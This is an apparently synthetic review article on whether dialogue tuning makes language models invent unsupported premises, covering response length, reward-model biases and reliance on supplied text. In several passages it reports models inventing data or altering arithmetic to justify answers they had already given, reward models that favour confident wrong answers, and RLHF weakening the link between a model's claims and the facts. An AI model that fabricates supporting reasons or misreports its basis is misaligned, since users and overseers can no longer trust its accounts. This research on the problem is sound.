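# Do chat models invent justifications more than base models? Dialogue tuning, response length and faithfulness to the supplied text

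## Base models, chat models and invented premises

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A chat model, also called an instruct model, is a base model that has been trained further, in a stage called post-training, to answer people instead of merely continuing their text. Both kinds make false statements, and both sometimes justify an answer with facts they weren't given. One hypothesis is that post-training makes models more likely to offer made-up reasons, because it lengthens answers and makes them less faithful to the text the user supplied. Testing this takes some care, because "post-training" refers to several procedures and "made-up" to several faults.

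### From a base model to a chat model

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more likely. The probability of a whole text is the product of these tokens' probabilities, which *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) writes as ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). This objective does not require the model to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with the same question about Germany, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out.

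The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example prompts and answers with the same next-token objective. They usually compute the loss only on the answers, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The model also picks up whatever the example answers have in common, including their length and how often they include explanations.

In preference tuning, people (or models used in their place) judge which of two whole answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and train the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the judged pairs. Both methods aim to raise the average of r(x, y) − β log [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)], where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The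 second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, p_ref, and developers set the strength of the penalty, β.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number and ignores the steps before it, so a correct answer gets the same reward even if the model invented one of those steps.

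The chat template is a set of markers that label each stretch of text as the system's instructions, the user's message or the assistant's reply. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's reply. A chat model is therefore still continuing a text, but the text is a labelled dialogue in which the next part is an answer. Whether to apply the template is one of several choices that complicate any comparison of a matched pair, meaning a base model and the chat model made from it.

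Lambert gives the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, as about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and roughly ten thousand RLVR prompts. He also compares a Tülu 3 model with Llama 3.1 405B Base on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 named Bush, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both models added information the prompt hadn't asked for, but the chat model's answer was much shorter. Anyone who claims that post-training lengthens answers therefore has to specify where the base model's answer ends.

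The distinction between base and chat models has also blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family whose training stages are all public. Before post-training, the base model goes through a 100-billion-token "midtraining" phase, in which the developers deliberately include instruction data and worked reasoning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but some of the text already resembles an assistant's responses. A small difference between such a base model and its chat version could mean that post-training has little effect, or that midtraining had already produced some of the same effect.

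### A constructed example

The following hypothetical example defines some terms. The supplied text, which is the passage in the prompt that the model should work from, reads, "The clinic opens at 9:00. On Tuesday Maria waited at the door and left at 8:50." The question is whether Maria saw a doctor there that morning.

A short answer might be, "No. She left at 8:50, before the clinic opened." A longer one might be, "No, Maria did not see a doctor. The clinic opens at 9:00 and she left at 8:50. Her appointment was not until 9:15, and she could not wait because she was due at work."

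| Claim in the longer answer | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maria did not see a doctor | Grounded | Follows from the two times |
| The clinic opens at 9:00 | Grounded | In the passage |
| Maria left at 8:50 | Grounded | In the passage |
| Her appointment was at 9:15 | Invented | The passage mentions no appointment |
| She was due at work and could not wait | Invented | The passage gives no motive |

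A claim is grounded if the supplied text supports it. The appointment and the job are invented premises because the answer uses them as reasons, but the text neither states nor implies them. Both answers are correctly "no", so they get the same score on a test that checks only the conclusion, and they would get the same RLVR reward.

The boundary between an invented premise and a reasonable assumption is not sharp. Even the terse answer assumes that Maria did not come back at ten and that no doctor let her in early. Most readers would accept those assumptions as part of ordinary reading, but few would accept a 9:15 appointment. Two careful annotators counting invented premises may therefore draw the line in different places.

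### Three failures that share a name

Many writers would call Maria's appointment a hallucination, but they would use the word for other things too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that researchers have no consensus definition, and that early work in language processing used the term for text that was unfaithful to a source. Later surveys divide hallucination into types. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, separates conflict with world knowledge from conflict with the input. Under conflict with the input it lists "context fabrication", meaning content that goes beyond what the source material covers, which is the nearest standard label for an invented premise. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) usefully requires any definition to specify what counts as the truth for the task, which part of it the model can see, and which source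 takes precedence when sources disagree. For the clinic question, the truth is the passage, the model can see all of it, and the passage takes precedence.

An answer can be tested in three separate ways: whether the supplied text supports its claims, whether those claims are true, and whether its stated reasons are what led the model to the answer. It can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two.

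Suppose the clinic is real and gives no appointments before 9:30, the model learned this in training, and its "no" depended on it. An answer citing the 9:30 rule then gives a true reason, and the one the model actually used, but the reason is not grounded in the passage, which doesn't mention the rule.

Suppose the passage has a misprint and the clinic really opens at 8:30. The terse answer is grounded, and the printed opening time produced it, but the answer is false. For many tasks, following the passage even when it is wrong is the right behaviour. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that extracts clinical notes, which should keep a patient's reported symptoms even where they conflict with medical knowledge.

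Changing 8:50 in the passage to 9:40 tests for the remaining failure. By 9:40 the clinic has been open for forty minutes, so the text no longer supports a "no". If the model still answers "no", the departure time did not decide its original answer, even though its explanation was true and grounded in the passage.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tests for this systematically by inserting a word into a problem, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the word. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model, was asked whether a text about a man sweeping the ground near a building entailed that the man was outdoors. It put 99.8% of its probability on "neutral", meaning the text does not settle the question. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", 93.8% of the probability moved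 to "entailment". The model's new explanation cited the sweeping, which is in the text, but did not mention "greyish".

Siegel and colleagues call this property explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depended on reasoning the model wrote beforehand. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but it may still describe the cause correctly. Longer explanations can look more faithful on the simplest version of the test, which is scored only on whether the explanation mentions the words that changed an answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input every time.

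A reason can also be grounded in the text and still fail to support the conclusion. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, scored the two properties separately. They called grounding "factuality", meaning agreement with the input rather than with the world, and support for the answer "consistency". In one of their examples InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, correctly reported that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then named Atzerodt as the older man. In another, its reason supported its answer but contradicted the passage. It gave a manga series 64 chapters, where the passage gave 24, and answered 64.

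Explanations that didn't match the text were more common than explanations that didn't support the answer. On a synthetic reading task in which InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations supported its answers, but only 51.6% were grounded in the text. A reader who checks only whether the explanation supports the answer will therefore miss most of the errors.

Not every departure from the text is an invention. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B and its chat version the same documents about the Batman villain the Penguin and asked who played him in the television series. The base model correctly answered Burgess Meredith. The chat model opened with "Based on the provided documents" and named Danny DeVito, whom the documents mention in connection with a film. It misread the documents and wrongly presented them as support for its answer, but it did not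 invent the name. Zahraei and colleagues study another kind of departure, in which a model suppresses or alters a claim in the source. Evidence of misreading or suppression helps show how closely a model follows its source, but is only indirect evidence about whether it makes up reasons.

### The hypothesis and its links

The hypothesis has four parts. Post-training lengthens answers. Longer answers contain more claims, or drift from the supplied text as they go on. Post-training also makes models rely less on the supplied text and more on parametric knowledge, meaning what they absorbed in training. The raters whose judgements guide preference tuning reward answers that give reasons, largely regardless of where the reasons came from.

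Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true, so they form only a loose chain and each needs its own test. A model could rely more on parametric knowledge without writing longer answers, and raters could reward reasons in answers of any length.

Training on user preferences may explain why chat models give longer answers. Lambert reports that average users often like longer answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, and that training on such preferences tends to make models wordier. The effect was common enough that the designers of two automatic evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length. But developers can also train for shorter, more direct answers, as Ettinger and colleagues did with the Instruct version of Olmo 3, partly by adjusting the lengths of the answers in its preference data.

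Chat models also differ widely from one another. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a measure of unnecessary length, on which gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, did best, ahead of newer systems including GPT-5. When a prompt lacked the information needed to act on it, many of the models gave generic help instead of asking for what was missing. These results compare chat models only with each other, so they cannot show that chat models are wordier than base models. If chat models wrote no more than their matched base models, with a fair stopping point for both, that would count against the claim that dialogue tuning lengthens responses. If chat models trained for brevity still invented premises as often as wordy ones, the lengthening might be real but irrelevant to how often models invent premises.

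Longer answers might contain more invented premises for two reasons. The weaker hypothesis is that each claim is as likely to be invented as in a short answer, but there are more claims. The stronger hypothesis is that claims become more likely to be invented as the answer goes on. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) associates some of the invented content in tuned models with attempts to extend a response, but its examples also include another kind of invention. A longer answer could also avoid inventing anything by using its extra sentences to quote the passage. The stronger hypothesis would be wrong if the share of unsupported claims stayed flat or fell as answers grew longer, and the weaker one would be wrong if long answers contained no more invented premises in total than short ones.

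The claim about parametric knowledge needs evidence that chat models rely on it more than base models do, because base models rely on it too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work in which models judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise by whether their pretraining data attested the conclusion, and not by the premise itself. The usual test measures context reliance, which is how often a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. If a chat model followed such passages at least as often as its base model, that would count against the claim. But the test only covers conflicts between text and memory, and the clinic passage contains no such conflict. It doesn't mention appointments, and a model might follow everything a text states and still fill in details the text omits.

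*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) cites research in which both people and the preference models trained on their judgements tended to prefer answers that flattered the user's opinion over truthful ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's explicit claims tracked facts it could observe, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to probe the model's own estimate of the facts, which worsened less than its explicit claims did.

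That is good evidence that training for user satisfaction can make a model's assertions depend less on what it has seen, but it does not show that raters favour reasons in particular. The direct test would show raters two answers that differ only in an invented reason, and a preference for the answer without it would count against the claim. An indirect test could use the models Ettinger and colleagues released that went straight from the base model to RLVR, in which a checker supplies the reward instead of a rater. One of them was trained only on mathematics. If these models invented premises as often as preference-tuned ones, raters could not be the main cause.

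No paper comparing chat and completion models appears to make all four claims together, so the hypothesis is best read as a combination of separate claims. The 2023 survey contains an early part of it, observing that SFT usually forces the model to complete every response, and that a model not trained to decline is more likely to fabricate when a question goes beyond its knowledge.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the whole question in *Dancing in Chains*. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, on question answering and summarization from supplied passages, then trained it further on conversational instruction data. Answers in the conversational data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries and 23 for the longer kind of question answering in the first stage. After the second stage, the model's answers were longer and its instruction-following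 score had risen from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness score, which estimates how far the passage supports what the model wrote, had fallen from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and full-sentence answers.

Wu and colleagues suspected that length alone might explain the fall, so they separated answers no longer than the reference answer from those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, and further in the long one, so length did not explain all of the fall.

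The experiment involved no preference tuning, so it provides no evidence about raters, and it did not measure whether the unsupported sentences served as reasons. Two features of the design also limit what it shows about ordinary chat models. First, the model had just been trained in grounded answering, so it had more grounding to lose than a raw base model would. Second, the researchers removed from the conversational data every example that came with a passage, to keep the two kinds of training separate, so the second stage gave the model no practice in working from a text.

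## Longer answers, longer conversations and unsupported claims

If each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ probability of containing at least one unsupported claim. That is 18.5% for 4 claims and 53.7% for 15. The longer answer is almost three times as likely to contain an unsupported claim, even though each of its claims is just as reliable.

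Drift is different because later claims are more likely to be unsupported than earlier ones. For example, the first claim might have a 1% chance of being unsupported, the second 2%, and so on up to 15% for the fifteenth.

| Pattern | Claims | Average rate per claim | Expected number unsupported | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 18.5% |
| Constant rate | 15 | 5% | 0.75 | 53.7% |
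| Drift | 4 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 9.7% |
| Drift | 15 | 8% | 1.2 | 71.8% |

The chance of at least one error rises with length under both patterns, so the share of answers containing an error isn't enough to distinguish them. The average error rate per claim does distinguish them, but it would mislead if reported alone. At a constant 5%, someone who reads the 15-claim answer still meets nearly four times as many unsupported claims as someone who reads the short one. A study therefore has to report both rates. If errors cluster instead of occurring independently, fewer answers contain one, but the expected number of errors stays the same.

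A hallucination rate per answer is easy to misread because longer answers have more room for errors. *HalluCXR* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on chest X-rays, and sorts their answers into fifths by length. In the second-shortest fifth (173 to 413 characters), 34.6% of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 97.3% in the longest fifth (1,881 characters or more). A constant error rate per character would produce nearly the same increase. If a 293-character answer, the midpoint of the second fifth's range, has a 34.6% chance of containing an error, the same rate per character gives an 1,881-character answer a chance of about 93%. The shortest fifth breaks the pattern, at 59.1%, because it includes many short outputs from one model, BiomedCLIP. So pooling different models can also distort the relationship between length and hallucination.

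Length also predicts errors in text-only models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that hallucinated answers are longer and more variable in length than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do. But a difficult question can make an answer both long and wrong, so showing that length causes errors requires an experiment that sets the length.

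### Why tuned models write more

If a model learns to match the length of its fine-tuning examples, examples written to be thorough should produce long answers. Direct evidence for this is limited. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, answers grew longer after training on long conversational examples, but those examples differed from the earlier training data in much more than length. Comparisons that start from a base model and vary only the thoroughness of the examples are hard to find.

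A case in the opposite direction at least shows that the choice of training examples matters. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, write ten answers to each of about 3,000 factual questions. For each question, they kept the answer with the highest share of correct claims, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of claims that a web search supported rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. An answer with few claims is easier to get entirely right, so choosing the most accurate answers can also favor shorter ones.

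The evidence on reward models is much better. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues studied three preference datasets, drawn from human ratings of long answers, upvotes on technical questions, and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies. Reward scores correlated strongly with length. In the same line of work, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes it, a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement of RLHF over supervised fine-tuning. The measure of improvement may also be biased toward length, since GPT-4, a common automatic judge, rates wordier answers higher.

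*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the correlation to the preference for longer answers that Lambert describes. The reward model learns this preference from the ratings, and the chat model's answers then grow longer with each round of training.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning from a preference reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to discourage padding, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Preference training can therefore improve judged quality with almost no increase in length. Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, so these figures show the effect of one more round of training rather than the full change from a base model.

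Newer reward models may have the opposite bias and favor shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite pattern, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

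Other researchers are trying to remove the length bias without reversing it. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers that separate the quality of the content from its wordiness. Whether preference tuning lengthens a given chat model's answers therefore depends on when and how its developers built the reward model.

Fein and colleagues found a second bias, which could encourage unsupported claims in answers of any length. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chat model with such a reward would discourage it from admitting doubt, even if the reward also kept its answers short.

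### Errors by length and by position

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They then split each biography into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google Search. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported. The figure fell to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. On 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

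The drift is therefore modest, and most of the increase in errors occurs because longer answers contain more facts. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains about 8.6 times as many errors as a 100-word one. A constant error rate would account for a factor of five, and drift accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

The decline also came early. The share of supported facts was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. A biography usually opens with its subject's nationality, profession and date of birth, which are the easiest facts to get right.

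Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that early errors lead to later ones. They altered the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue. The later sentences were no less accurate than before (91.2% against 90.8%). In unaltered biographies, an error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no detectable effect on later facts.

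They also tested whether the amount of preceding text alone makes a model less accurate. They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career, placed after a section on early life. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words had a negligible effect on the career section's accuracy, which went from 92.50% to 92.26%.

They favour the explanation that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on either early life or career alone, 86.0% of its facts were supported, compared with 88.3% when it divided the 400 words between the two topics. This test is indirect, because nobody can observe a model running out of reliable facts, and the experiments used only one model. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that length by itself makes an answer less accurate.

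GPT-4o relied on parametric knowledge in these tests, not a supplied text, but the same explanation applies when a model answers from a supplied text. The clinic passage contains only a few facts. A model that has stated them all and still has ten claims to make must repeat itself, draw inferences or invent something. With a forty-page report, it could write a much longer answer before running out of facts. On this account, the risk of unsupported claims depends on the answer's length relative to the amount of relevant material.

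A study of image descriptions provides some support for that. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that hallucinations appeared earlier in the answer when the researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area, and also when they supplied two sentences describing the image and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with less to describe, although the researchers attribute the result more broadly to the role of context.

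Summarizing long documents directly tests whether a model drifts from the supplied text. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), Yang, Yoon and colleagues gave chat models Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for summaries up to 30% of the original length. They divided each summary into fifths and used a second model to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supported each claim.

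| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 3,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

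At every source length, Llama's summaries became less faithful towards the end. Mistral's mostly did not, and at several source lengths the opening was the least faithful part. Since both are chat models, dialogue tuning doesn't always cause this decline.

The scoring method could exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a claim that follows only from two sentences together may get a low score. "Maria did not see a doctor" is one such claim. Summaries often end with general statements that draw on several parts of the source. Yang and colleagues partly answer this objection by scoring human-written news summaries in the same way. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while the scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6.

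They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As summaries grew, most of the models, but not Mistral, put more of their attention on their own text. This fits the pattern in the scores, but a contrast between so few models is weak evidence that the shift in attention caused it. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the biography experiment, in which several hundred words of the model's own text did no harm. The difference may be that the biography task gave GPT-4o no document for its own text to draw attention away from.

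One remedy they tried was to have Llama summarize a document in pieces and then merge the results, which raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Another was to use LongWriter, a model of the same size that its developers had fine-tuned on long outputs and then trained with DPO. It scored 0.70 on the last fifth and also beat Llama on most of the earlier fifths. Training a model to write at length evidently doesn't have to make the end of its answers worse.

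### When length and error rates come apart

Length is not the only cause of errors, because answers with similar numbers of claims can have different error rates. Several examples come from reasoning models, which are chat models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out extended working before they answer.

Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. Precision is the share of claims that a web search supported, and detail is the number of supported claims per answer. Both are averages over six benchmarks.

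| Model | Type | Precision | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Non-reasoning | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |

QwQ had lower precision but gave more detail, as the length hypothesis would predict. R1 had lower precision and gave less detail. This doesn't mean R1's answers were shorter, because detail counts only supported claims. Dividing detail by precision gives a total of roughly 55 to 60 claims per answer for both DeepSeek models. The unsupported share still rose by ten percentage points, so something other than length must account for most of the difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy.

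They also trained a model to write more and make fewer errors. Starting again from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used a reward that combined precision, detail and a judgement of whether the answer was better than the original model's. The original model made 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer. With a heavy weight on detail, the trained model made about a third more claims in total, with 44.2 supported and 17.0 unsupported.

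A judge preferred that version's answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time, because some of the added facts were beside the point. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes padded its answer with correct facts about immigration law. The model trained without a separate reward for detail won 54.4% of comparisons and made only 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, though its answers were shorter than those of the version that gave the most detail.

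More reasoning can also reduce errors in an already capable model. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models legal questions and required a citation for each factual claim. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of 1,267 sampled claims with reasoning switched off, and 25.7% of 1,477 at the highest reasoning setting. The number of hallucinated claims therefore fell from about 590 to 380, even though the sample contained more claims. The sample took at most five claims from each answer, so the real difference in length was probably larger. However, GPT-5.2 did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. Claude Opus 4.5 made more claims at its high setting than at its low one, but its hallucination rate barely changed.

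In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models answer when there are no facts to draw on. They recombined parts of real names to create more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not appear in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models about them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it treated an invented entity, such as the "Delta Air train crash", as real. The reasoning models generally hallucinated more than the ordinary chat models, but a larger reasoning budget did not make them hallucinate more. When asked what an invented term meant, GPT-OSS-20B gave an answer 54.8% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 41.0% at medium. Its hallucination rate also fell on every other type of question.

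Part of that fall may be an artefact, because Jung and Gonen counted only completed answers, and at medium and high settings the model often reached its token limit before it finished. If the model tended to run out of tokens on questions it would have got wrong, the medium setting would look better than it was. Also, a reasoning budget controls the length of the working before the answer, which is different from the length of the answer.

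In a small check in the same work, Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had correctly declined to treat a nonexistent thing as real. About a third went on to make specific claims about something related, and nearly half of those contained false information. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly doubted the Delta Air train crash, then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a derailment near the Atlanta airport. Its initial doubt was a sufficient answer, and the error came entirely from the text that followed.

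All of these comparisons are between chat models or between reasoning settings, and none includes a base model. They are evidence that length is not a complete explanation, but they don't show how chat models differ from base models.

### Longer conversations

A conversation adds length in another way. Each new answer follows everything the user and the model have already written, including the model's mistakes.

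The legal questions that Fan and colleagues used come from a benchmark of 950 opening questions that also covers medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second model, playing the user, wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three turns. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three subjects that required citations but fell in programming.

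The researchers attribute the rise to models building on their own errors, and some of the evidence supports this. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns. That was the highest rate among the seven model configurations they examined, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. If most incorrect references are not repeated, repetition is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The questions also change between turns. Follow-ups about a legal case or a paper often require finer detail, which a model is less likely to have learned, while the programming conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. The effect of turn number is therefore mixed with the effect of difficulty. A cleaner test would be to ask the third question on its own and compare the answer with the one given in the conversation.

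The programming results also use a different unit. Fan and colleagues judged each programming answer as a whole, because a function that looks nonexistent in isolation might be defined elsewhere in the answer. In the other subjects they judged individual claims. The benchmark's overall averages, including a 60% average for Claude Opus 4.5, therefore mix rates per claim with rates per answer.

The most relevant result for faithfulness to a text comes from giving models web search. On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, with reasoning on in both cases. The share whose content the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The model usually cited a real paper but still attributed details to it that the paper did not contain. Some of these errors may have occurred because the models often could not open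 the PDF files that search returned.

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested eight chat models on 800 travel problems, such as finding the average gap between trains or the price of a hotel booking. In one version, the model received the problem and the data in a single prompt. In the other, the same question came at the end of a conversation with a travel assistant, which had already retrieved the same data. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems and substantially lower in the dialogue.

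The same trained model answered both versions, so the experiment tests the dialogue format at the time of use but not dialogue training. If dialogue training caused the gap, a matched base model should lose less when its prompt changes from an isolated problem to a transcript of a conversation, but the experiment did not include one.

Even so, some of the errors are clear cases of invented premises. The researchers read answers to problems that a model had solved in isolation but got wrong in the dialogue, and found that several models tended to state a conclusion first and justify it afterwards. For example, Command A priced a hotel stay at £1,024, then listed costs of £750, £365 and £73 as adding up to that total, when they add up to £1,188.

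In that case the model altered the arithmetic to fit its answer, but in others it altered the data. Qwen3 30B was asked how often trains ran one evening. The correct interval was 60 minutes, but the model answered 30 and listed nine departures at half-hour intervals, inventing every second one. The list would have supported the answer if those trains had existed. Kartáč and colleagues suggest that the model may have made them up to justify what it had already said. The answer came before the list, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

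Models also altered the question. A user wanted restaurants open for at least an hour within a certain period, but Qwen3 235B looked for places open "for at least a moment". Qwen3 30B restricted another search to moderately priced restaurants, although the user hadn't mentioned price. These changes can make a wrong answer look well supported, because the listed restaurants may satisfy the model's altered condition. The analysis gives examples of each kind of error but doesn't count them, so it doesn't establish how common invented data were.

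Long answers cannot explain the drop in scores, because the models wrote considerably shorter answers in the dialogue than on the isolated problems. Brevity may have contributed to the drop. In the dialogue, the models often skipped the step-by-step work that they generally did before reaching a conclusion on isolated problems.

The researchers then changed one feature of the setting at a time. The number of turns was the most important factor they found. Merging the user's messages into a single turn raised scores, and adding earlier turns to the isolated version lowered them. Removing the assistant's search and booking tools often raised scores too. When the problem was isolated, telling models that they were a friendly travel assistant lowered scores for about half of them. Telling models to take more time over questions that needed reasoning raised some scores in the dialogue, but the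 answers stayed as short as before.

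## How fine-tuning changes reliance on the supplied text

Kartáč and colleagues varied only the prompt, but two other groups studied how training changes a model's use of the supplied text. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models at regular intervals during fine-tuning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, compared base and chat models with and without the chat template, then altered the fine-tuning to reduce the loss of context-awareness they had found. Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning in their own training runs, so preference tuning can't explain the changes those runs produced.

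### Conflicts between a passage and memory

When a passage agrees with what a model already knows, a correct answer could come from either source. Goyal and colleagues therefore used passages that contradict well-known facts. In one, an earthquake in 2030 destroys most of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. When asked for the capital of Afghanistan, a model answers "Herat" if it relies on the passage and "Kabul" if it relies on parametric knowledge. They measured context reliance as the share of outputs that contained the passage's answer, and separately counted outputs that contained the memorized one.

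The researchers built new tests because older ones often used passages that contradicted themselves. Software had swapped the names in real passages but missed some occurrences. For one new test, the researchers wrote biographies of 500 real people to a fixed pattern, so that a simple script could replace every occurrence of a fact. Another has 400 questions about passages written by ChatGPT, including one passage that credits the astronomer Johannes Kepler with the *Iliad*. A third gives the model an instruction instead of a passage. The model must write a phrase that ends in "heavy" and starts with "Absence makes the heart grow", which most people would finish with "fonder".

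The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three public sets of instructions and answers (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). They repeated the conflict tests every 50 training steps (a step is one update of the model on a batch of examples). They also tracked each model's average score on four standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning.

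### A rise followed by a fall

As Llama 2 was fine-tuned on TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the ChatGPT passages alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On the altered sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. The benchmark average kept improving long after context reliance peaked. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion and found it with all three models and all three datasets.

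In this case, later fine-tuning cancelled most of an early gain, but the tuned model still followed passages slightly more often than its base model (35% against 30%). The starting 30% may also be too low, because the researchers put every question into the fine-tuning dataset's instruction template, which was new to the base model. Some of the early rise may therefore come from learning the format, though that can't explain the later fall.

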